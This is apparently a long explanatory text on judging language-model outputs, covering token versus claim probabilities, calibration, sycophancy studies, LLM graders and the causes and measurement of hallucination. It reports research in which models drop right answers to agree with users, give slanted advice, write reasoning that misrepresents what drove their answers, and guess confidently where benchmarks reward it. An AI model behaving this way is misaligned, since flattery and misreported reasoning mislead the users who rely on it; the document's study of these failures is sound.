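|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "Paris" 40%, "It" 36%, "The" 21% | "It" |
| It | "is" 99% | "is" |
| It is | "Paris" 98% | "Paris" |
| It is Paris | a marker that ends the answer, nearly 100% | the end marker |

The probability of this whole answer is 0.36 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 35%. On another run the software might draw "Paris" first and stop there.

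Developers can make the draw more or less random with the same temperature formula that corrects a classifier's calibration. At a temperature of 0.5, the three opening tokens would have probabilities of 48%, 39% and 13%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software comes to pick the most probable token every time. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) points out that even then the answer may vary between runs, because small differences in hardware and in how requests are grouped can change the arithmetic. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the single sample a user sees. A user who sees one answer learns little about what else the model might have written.

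A language model is also trained much like a classifier. A classifier's penalty on each training case is usually −ln(probability of the correct label), and a language model's penalty at each step is the same, with the token that came next as the correct label. If the training text continues with "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 40% incurs a penalty of 0.92, and one that gave it 80% incurs 0.22. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the main difference from training an image classifier is that the predictions within a text are correlated with each other.

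There is a further difference in what counts as the right label. A biopsied lesion has one diagnosis, but a sentence can continue in several acceptable ways. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) accordingly treats the target for each context as a distribution over possible next tokens. Even a perfect predictor would spread its probability over many of them. The "correct" token is also simply the one that the document's author used, whether or not the resulting statement was true. (There is a theorem that links how often a model generates false statements to how well it could classify statements as valid, but the penalty itself depends only on the text.)

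### The probability of a token and the probability of a claim

In the example, the model can answer "Paris" (40%), "It is Paris" (35%) or "The capital is Paris" (20%). These answers all make the same claim, and their combined probability is 95%. But software that reported the probability of the displayed text would show 35% to a user who got "It is Paris". A skin-lesion classifier doesn't have this problem, because it has only one label for "malignant".

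Length makes the problem worse. If each token in a correct 200-token answer has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.004%. The probability is this low only because there were many other ways to write the answer.

To get something closer to a classifier's score, researchers can add up the probabilities of all answers that mean the same thing:

*P*(meaning *k*) = Σ *P*(answer *z*), over all answers *z* that mean *k*

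Nobody can list every possible answer, so *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimated the sum from samples. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question, had another model group them by meaning where the wording varied, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. They tested base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on trivia and mathematics questions. When these models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence was close to their accuracy, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

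This is surprising, since the training does not explicitly involve meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a model gave one meaning a 70% probability on each of a set of questions, but that meaning was correct on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every answer with that meaning would reduce the training penalty, so training should already have made this correction if it was easy to learn. It is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give an answer that means "Paris".

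The grouped probabilities are well calibrated, but users rarely see them. A tool that highlights improbable tokens may be highlighting an unusual turn of phrase even when the fact is secure. Wording can also raise a token's probability without making the fact more secure. In the table, "Paris" gets 98% partly because the preceding words leave little else to say. But when an answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the token's probability is the answer's probability, and users can test its calibration with the same methods they would use for a classifier.

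### Answers without a list

A fixed list of labels is a handicap when an input fits none of them. In *GIM*, Amit, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to sort points into three groups. When they gave it points from a fourth group, it assigned them to one of the three with high confidence. A language model that is asked to classify a lesion but shown a photograph of a coffee stain can write that it isn't a lesion.

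Because a language model writes free-form text, its answer can be partly right, so "accuracy" means little unless we know what was counted. Suppose a model writes answers with ten factual claims each, and 95% of the claims are true. If the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the answers are entirely true. If the errors cluster in a few answers, the share could be much higher. In the independent case, a developer could fairly report the model's accuracy as either 95% or 60%, so users need to know whether the published figure counts claims or whole answers.

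The user needs to check the claim their decision depends on, which may be a small part of the text. Research offers limited guidance here. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the evidence on reliance comes from systems that gave yes-or-no or multiple-choice advice, and that it is unclear how far the findings extend to open-ended work.

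### Tasks without a test set

A language model's task can change from one request to the next, while a classifier's task stays the same even when distribution shift changes its cases. The Epic model always predicts sepsis, but one person may ask a language model to translate a letter and then interpret a blood test. No single test set represents that mixture of tasks, and success at one is a poor guide to success at another. Anthis and colleagues describe AI systems that could summarise vast amounts of text but miscount the letters in a common word.

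A published score also applies to a particular set-up. Lin explains that different products can use the same model with different standing instructions, search tools and sampling settings. A score from a test that allowed web search is weak evidence of how the same model performs without it.

A user with a recurring task can build a small test from past questions whose answers are now known. Thirty questions can be enough to identify a bad model, but they are too few to confirm that a model is good, because one that gets 27 right could plausibly have a true accuracy on such questions anywhere from 74% to 97%. The test also has to use prompts the user would really write.

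### Wording, earlier turns and the user's opinion

A classifier that takes only a photograph as input gives the same score whatever the dermatologist suspects. A language model's input includes the whole conversation, so its answer can change with details that don't affect the correct answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which words such as "more" or "less" steered models towards different answers to logically equivalent questions about mathematical comparisons.

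The best-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models whose weights are public. They asked each question on its own and then with an opinion attached, such as "I think the answer is X". On average, the answers changed as follows:

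| Answer without an opinion | User's opinion | Change | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right to wrong | 19.5% |
| Right | Right | Right to wrong | 4.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong to right | 52.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong to right | 9.6% |

In the second row, some right answers became wrong even though the user had just supplied the right one, so part of the 19.5% may be general sensitivity to extra text. Most of it still looks like deference, which was greater on harder questions. In geography, a wrong opinion from the user overturned 11% of right answers on the easiest questions and 43% on the hardest, where users most need an independent view.

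The phrasing of the opinion mattered too. Accuracy fell from 57% to 28% when the prompt said "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong, although Seo and colleagues concede that this wording may lead the model to continue a story in which it shares the belief. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Users who claimed expertise had hardly more influence than users who disclaimed it. On the hardest questions, the models also gave their answers slightly higher probabilities after a wrong opinion, so users could not have spotted the problem from the probabilities.

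Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain why a model changes some answers but not others when a user suggests a different one. Using multiple-choice questions, they measured how far the model's own answer led the suggested one in log-odds, and how much the suggestion reduced that lead. Suppose a suggestion reduces the lead by 3 units. An answer with a lead of 2 (odds of about 7 to 1) will change, and one with a lead of 6 (about 400 to 1) will not. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore give the user's opinion as much weight as other models do, but start with larger leads. Larger leads also make its wrong answers harder for a user to correct.

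Naming an option was enough to affect the answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which option is correct, yet it had at least half the effect of saying that a professor had chosen B. A doctor who writes "could this be melanoma?" therefore moves the answer a little by naming a diagnosis.

Models changed their answers more often when the user objected after they had answered. When the user included "I think the answer is X" in the question, models that had been through later training switched from a right answer to X in 12% to 52% of cases. When the user sent the same sentence as a reply to the model's answer, these models switched in 61% to 100% of cases. Even "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which contains no argument, led models to drop 6% to 52% of the right answers they had held most firmly. Asking "are you sure?" is therefore a poor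 test of an answer, since the model may change it only because of the objection. The main experiments used fairly small models that replied with a single letter and no reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

The tendency persists in newer models. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each request stated which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, though the imbalance has not grown since 2024.

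Such advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make decisions such as dividing money or forecasting share prices, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones, but it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People seem to have picked up useful information despite the slant. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the convergence largely disappeared.

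A model also should not ignore what its user says. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that sycophancy is closely connected to the legitimate use of information in a prompt, so suppressing sycophancy may make a model worse at using that information. A user who has a relevant test result should include it in the prompt.

A model's agreement is stronger evidence if the user doesn't state their own conclusion first. Suppose a doctor with a diagnosis in mind asks a model for a second opinion without revealing it, and the model names her diagnosis 60% of the time when she is right and 10% of the time when she is wrong. Agreement then multiplies the odds that she is right by 6. If she states her diagnosis first, the model might agree 80% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong. The model is now correct more often in the cases where she is right,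 but its agreement only doubles the odds.

When users ask about their own conduct, it may also help to describe the situation as someone else's. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared the verdicts of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on people's accounts of personal conflicts. When the models replied to the person instead of judging the account independently, most of the verdicts that changed went from blaming the person to not blaming them.

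### What later training does to the probabilities

Base models are well calibrated under some conditions, but most people use models that developers have trained further to be helpful. This later training changes the same internal numbers that store the model's knowledge, as Lin stresses, so it is not a filter that can be removed. It can also change what the probabilities mean.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model faces many questions of one kind, each with two possible answers, and the answer it favours is right 70% of the time. Let *p* be the probability it gives to that answer. In the first stage of training, the average penalty is

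−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. The penalty therefore pushes the probability towards the true frequency. Now suppose later training gives one point for each right answer. The average reward is

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*,

which is highest at *p* = 1. The model earns most by always giving its favoured answer, although that answer is still wrong 30% of the time. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the effect.

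Measurements broadly agree with this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences between answers. Preference training, unlike training on examples, does not use the original penalty. Yao and colleagues found that, after all their training, models gave their chosen answers on a general-knowledge test a median probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Their accuracy had changed by only a few points while their confidence rose.

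Models can also be underconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues found when base models wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions. On school-level problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, even when it made up a modest share of them. A model cannot easily predict its answer before it has done the reasoning, so the explanation for good calibration doesn't apply here.

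Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when the agreement among its sampled answers reflects how likely they are to be right. Calibration results for a base model don't carry over to the product built on it, so users need results for the product itself, tested on the kind of question they ask and with the reasoning setting they use.

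### Wrong answers that come with reasons

When a classifier mislabels a malignant lesion, it outputs "benign" and perhaps a score. This output looks like any correct "benign", so the user can judge it only by the score and the classifier's error rate. A language model's wrong answer may also include a description of the lesion, an explanation and a reference.

The text a language model adds to a label gives the user more to check. If the model mentions a lesion's irregular border, a dermatologist can look at the border, and if it cites a guideline, she can read it. Checking these details can expose an error that the label alone would not reveal.

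The reasons a model gives can also make a wrong answer more convincing without making it easier to detect. The model produces its reasons in the same way as its conclusion, one probable token at a time, and they may not describe how it reached the conclusion. Vandeventer and colleagues, who work on a competing type of model, cite experiments by Turpin and others in which models' written reasoning misrepresented what had influenced their answers. A reason is useful evidence if the user can verify it and the conclusion follows from it. The presence of a reason or its fluent wording is much weaker evidence.

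### Language models as labellers and graders

People also use language models to do a classifier's job. A researcher might use one to sort thousands of political speeches by topic, and a company might use one to mark customer-service replies as correct or incorrect. The task and the list of possible outputs are fixed in these uses, so the methods for evaluating classifiers apply again. A user can have people label a sample of cases and compare their labels with the model's in a confusion matrix.

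Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a grader that recognises 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). If it marks 1,000 answers of which half are correct, the expected result is:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader marks "correct"** | 450 | 150 | 600 |
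| **Grader marks "incorrect"** | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The grader reports that 60% are correct, when the true figure is 50%. For a better set in which 90% are correct, it would report 84%. The raw marks thus shrink an improvement of 40 points to 24. Someone who knows the error rates can undo this:

*True share correct* = (share marked correct + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

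For the first set, this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50. The formula corrects the total but not the individual marks. A quarter of the answers the grader marked "correct" are still incorrect.

The error rates have to come from answers that people have marked. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 such answers to estimate the true share to within about five percentage points. People could instead mark 200 answers from the set in question and not use the language model at all. On a collection of paired chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues found that human marks alone gave a more precise estimate than any of the seven graders they tested. On an easier benchmark, combining a grader with human marks did better than human marks alone.

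The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the new cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with sensitivity + specificity − 1, the number that the formula divides by. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When Gemma 4 31B marked two models' mathematics answers, the figures were 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, the figure was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Dividing by 0.18 magnifies any mistake in the inputs more than fivefold. When Fiedler used the grader's error rates on one model's answers to correct both models' marks, one comparison favoured the worse model with high confidence. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs human marks for answers from both.

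Labels that are mostly right can still mislead a researcher who draws conclusions from the totals, as happened with the software that labelled children's voices. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by finding one that did not exist. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology with some models, so a good result on one labelling task does not guarantee a good result on another.

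The prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in this risk, so careful wording is not a remedy. But a researcher who tried several models and prompts, and kept whichever combination gave the result they wanted, could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect. Choosing the model and prompt in advance prevents this kind of selection. In some of the tests, 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. However, small human samples miss more real effects, and even 1,000 human labels left an overall risk of about 20%.

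Models are also still sensitive to the order of the options. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 pairs and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the second position in 68 pairs and the first in 38, so the problem varies greatly between models. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, it is usually worst when the candidates are close in quality, which is also when a user most wants help.

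The order of the options may hardly matter when the list is short and the labels are distinct. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating lists of three to five options changed at most 2.4% of the labels from Gemma 4 31B. But *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most models' choices clustered near the beginning of a list of 160 options.

Shuffling the options can reduce the effect of their order on a grader's verdict, and it takes few extra runs. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when graders choose a score from a list, averaging over about three random orders of the scores achieves most of the possible gain in agreement with people. Giving the grader more time to reason did not reliably help. When a grader compares two options, a user can run both orders and have a person judge the cases where the verdict changes.

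### What to do differently

| Property | Classifier | Language model | What the user should do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Applies to a label | Applies to a token, given the text so far | Don't read a token's probability as the chance that a claim is true |
| Possible outputs | A fixed list | Any text, including partly right text | Judge claims separately, starting with the one the decision depends on |
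| Task | The same each time | Whatever the prompt asks for | Test the model on past questions of the same kind |
| Effect of the user's opinion | None, unless it is part of the input data | Can change the answer | Give the evidence first and the opinion later, if at all |
| Calibration | Developers can often repair it with labelled cases | Later training and written reasoning can disturb it | Look for results on the released product, not its base model |
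| Appearance of errors | The same as a correct label | Fluent text, often with reasons | Verify the reasons instead of counting them |
| Use for labelling or grading | A confusion matrix applies if the cases are similar | It applies to one model, prompt and type of case | Have people label a sample, fix the prompt in advance and vary the order of options |

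## Why do language models give false answers, and how often?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered with a statistical-sounding term, Claude with the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of "I don't know".

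*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses this example to introduce a two-part explanation. A model that imitates its training text well will make some errors even if that text contains none. Later training doesn't remove the errors because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing.

### Generating answers and recognising valid ones

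The argument treats the language model as a classifier of whole answers. Every plausible response to a question is either valid or an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues define an "is it valid" task, which is to label each response in a test set as valid or as an error. Half of the test set consists of valid responses, each as frequent as it is in the kind of text the model learns from. The other half consists of errors, all equally frequent.

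Any language model can do this task because it gives every response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. It labels a response "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Each error makes up 1/|E| of the error half of the test set, so a response that is more frequent than that in the training text is more likely to come from the valid half.

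The theorem links the model's mistakes on this task to the errors it generates:

*generative error rate* ≥ 2 × *misclassification rate* − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses. It is usually far smaller than |E|, the number of possible errors, so |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, is a narrow measure of calibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

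The bound holds because each kind of classification mistake has a counterpart in what the model writes:

- **Accepting an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the whole test set. If the classifier accepts it, the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test set.
- **Rejecting a valid response.** Suppose the rejected valid responses make up 10% of the test set. They then make up 20% of the training text, because only half of the test set comes from that text. If δ is zero, the model also puts 20% of its probability below the cut-off. Valid responses can absorb very little of this, since each one below the cut-off gets at most 1/|E|, or |V|/|E| for all of them together. The rest must go to errors.

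Adding the two gives the formula. Training should also keep δ small, for the same reason it tends to leave base models well calibrated.

Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday, and people who write about birthdays always give a date. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. The model has no reason to favor any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets the valid half of the test set wrong, a misclassification rate of 50%. The model's output and the training text both lie entirely below the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

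A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would no longer imitate its training text. The theorem allows for this. All of the model's output would lie above the cut-off and none of the training text would, so δ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would only partly help. If writers answered 40% of birthday questions and declined the rest, a model that lacked the answers but copied those proportions would still give a wrong date about 40% of the time. It would match how often people decline rather than decline whenever it lacked the answer.

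### Birthdays, capitals and spelling

A method devised by Alan Turing can be used to estimate how often a model will be asked for a fact that its training data lacks. If a fifth of the birds in a birdwatcher's log belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird is a new species is about a fifth. Likewise, if 20% of the training statements about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of similar questions will concern a birthday that is missing from the training data.

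Kalai and colleagues turn this into a second theorem. For arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training statements that appear exactly once. The exact bound subtracts corrections, which shrink as the training set grows. With 100 million statements about birthdays, 20% of them appearing once, and δ at zero, the bound is about 18%.

The theorem uses the facts a model has seen once to estimate how many others it has not seen. It does not imply that the model gets the once-seen facts wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses only about the rest. Its error rate is still close to the share of facts seen once. A real model may also forget facts it has seen, which would add errors. Kalai and colleagues cite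 later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely fit the predicted relationship.

Country capitals are as arbitrary as birthdays, but each appears in the training text many times. Almost none appear only once, so the theorem implies no minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Spelling, unlike capitals and birthdays, follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelling that was not in its training text.

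Some errors occur because a model is badly suited to a pattern. Language models can fail at a task as simple as counting the letters in a word because they process tokens instead of letters. Kalai and colleagues also give the example of systems, common in the 1980s and 1990s, that predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a system cannot determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. On a pair of such sentences, one with "she" and one with "he", it must be wrong at least half the time.

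Invented references are harder to explain. Authors publicise their work, so most publications appear in several places, and the theorem would predict few errors. Yet models have often made references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store a list of titles than a database.

Relying on a model is therefore riskier for an obscure, arbitrary detail, such as a date from a single obituary, than for a well-known fact or a rule of grammar, even when the model states all of them equally fluently.

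### What the theorem does not show

The theorem concerns models that have completed only the first stage of training, in which they learn to imitate text. It does not show that the products people use must hallucinate, because later training can teach a model to decline to answer, and search can supply a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination results from how language models are trained and scored, and is not an inherent defect.

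A model that learns to abstain will be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it no longer reproduces the frequencies in its training text. It may still be able to report its confidence accurately.

The theorem also gives no error rate for any actual product. It assumes training text without errors, questions that resemble the training text, and only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. Nobody knows what share of the facts in a commercial model's training data appears only once, so users cannot calculate a minimum error rate from the formula and must rely on measured error rates.

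### Why scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but its instructions could still lead a grader to score "I don't know" lower than an answer with factual errors, at 3 or 4 points out of 10 compared with 5 or 6.

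Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with these results:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

In the first test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini was right 43% of the time when it gave an answer, compared with 21% for o4-mini. The researchers then told both models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower in the first test because it abstained more often, not because it was less able to answer the questions correctly.

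### Setting a price on wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, and the same method works for models. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score of answering is

*q* − *L*(1 − *q*),

which is above zero when *q* > *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is called *t*. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. The dermatologist's 9% threshold for a biopsy came from the same kind of calculation.

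The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Expanding an acronym wrongly does little harm, but a wrong figure for a lift's safe load could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or abstain.

To test the proposal, they used a simple precaution against hallucination. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. They ran this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four models that were then among the most capable. Their accuracy and net scores imply the following rates when the questions did not mention scoring:

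| Model | Right, without precaution | Wrong, without precaution | Right, with precaution | Wrong, with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The precaution removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy for every model. A developer who judged models by accuracy alone would have had a reason to leave it out.

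The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the precaution improved every model's score, for example from 18 to 30 points out of 100 for GPT-5. With no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers replaced the precaution with a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Every model's score still rose by one or two points, but that gain is less informative about the precaution.

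The experiment shows that a useful precaution can lower a model's accuracy score, but not how often developers have rejected one for that reason.

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, stating the scoring rule improved all four models' scores even without the precaution, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4. Users can do something similar by writing in a prompt that a wrong answer would have serious consequences and that "I don't know" is acceptable. But the models still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only with more than a 75% chance of being right, but the negative scores mean that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong.

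### Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate

Newer measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark of factual knowledge, which covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models cannot search and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

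The benchmark has three main measures:

- *Accuracy* = correct ÷ all questions
- *Net score* = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- *Hallucination rate* = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate excludes questions the model got right, so a low rate means the model seldom gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

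In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, with 79%, and on net score, with 67. The difference between these two figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly. Per 100 questions, it therefore gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and the other 9 are abstentions or partially correct answers. These counts give very different error rates depending on the question a user asks:

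| Question | Calculation | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often is it wrong, out of all questions? | 12/100 | 12% |
| How often is it wrong when it answers? | 12/91 | 13% |
| How often is it wrong when it doesn't give the right answer? | 12/21 | 57% |

(The second row treats the other 9 questions as abstentions. If some were partially correct answers, the figure would be slightly lower.)

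Someone reading an answer needs to know the chance that it is false, which is 13%. A reader who used the 57% hallucination rate instead would reject far too many right answers. The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 replaced one of its abstentions with a right answer, it would have 80 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

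The hallucination rate can also make two models look different when their answers are about equally reliable. In Jackson and colleagues' first results, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 44% of GPT-5's answers and 42% of Haiku's were correct, so Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers mainly because it answered far fewer questions.

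Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate in the current results, about 4%. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, so neither Gemini version can score above 64. Given their hallucination rate, their accuracy can be at most about 65%. They therefore answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, but they are wrong on at most 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2.

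Which model is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Gemini 4 answers 60% of questions correctly, which would make it wrong on 1.6%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Gemini 4 about 58. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 scores 43 and Gemini 4 about 55. A user who can easily check answers might prefer Fable 5.2 because it answers more questions correctly, while one who cannot check them might prefer Gemini 4 because it abstains more often.

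A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest rate in the results, 8%, presumably because it declines most questions.

These results are not comparable with those from November 2025, when Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of only 4.8. The benchmark has since been cut from 6,000 questions to 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The best models have clearly improved, since they now score higher on a harder test, but the two scores do not show by how much.

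The error rates also apply only to hard questions answered without search. Jackson and colleagues designed the questions so that only an expert would know the answers, and filtered them using the results of leading models. A model that gets 13% of its answers wrong on these questions should do much better on everyday ones.

Scoring has begun to change since the 2025 review of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its overall ranking of models. This gives developers some reason to train models to abstain, but the incentive is uneven. At Fable 5.2's level, replacing an abstention with a right answer would slightly lower the model's overall score, because the hallucination rate would rise by almost three points for each point of accuracy gained.

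### How errors add up in long answers

Benchmarks of this kind ask for one fact at a time, but people often ask for summaries, plans and explanations. As in the earlier example of ten-claim answers, *n* independent claims that are each right with probability *p* are all right with probability *pⁿ*:

| Accuracy of each claim | All 10 claims right | All 30 claims right | All 100 claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
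| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a model is right on 98% of claims, almost half of its 30-claim answers will contain at least one error. For 95% of those answers to be free of errors, the model would have to be right on about 99.8% of claims.

Real errors are seldom independent. If 98% of claims are right, a 30-claim answer contains 0.6 errors on average, but the share of answers that are entirely right depends on how the errors are distributed. It could be as high as 98% if the errors all fell in the same few answers, but would be only 40% if no answer had more than one. Errors probably cluster somewhat, since a model that knows little about a topic is likely to get several claims about it wrong. A multi-step calculation is an extreme case, because one early mistake can make every later result wrong.

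Whether a single error matters depends on the use. A reader who wants a general impression of a topic loses little if one claim in thirty is wrong, but someone who copies all thirty into a contract or a patient's notes needs every one to be right. Asking only for the facts that are needed can help, since each extra claim could be wrong.

### Error rates when models can search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The software retrieves pages and adds their text to the model's input, so the model can copy a birthday that wasn't in its training data. But a page may be wrong, out of date or about someone else, and the model may misreport what it contains. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for example to understand an acronym in the question.

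News is the most closely studied case. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about current affairs.

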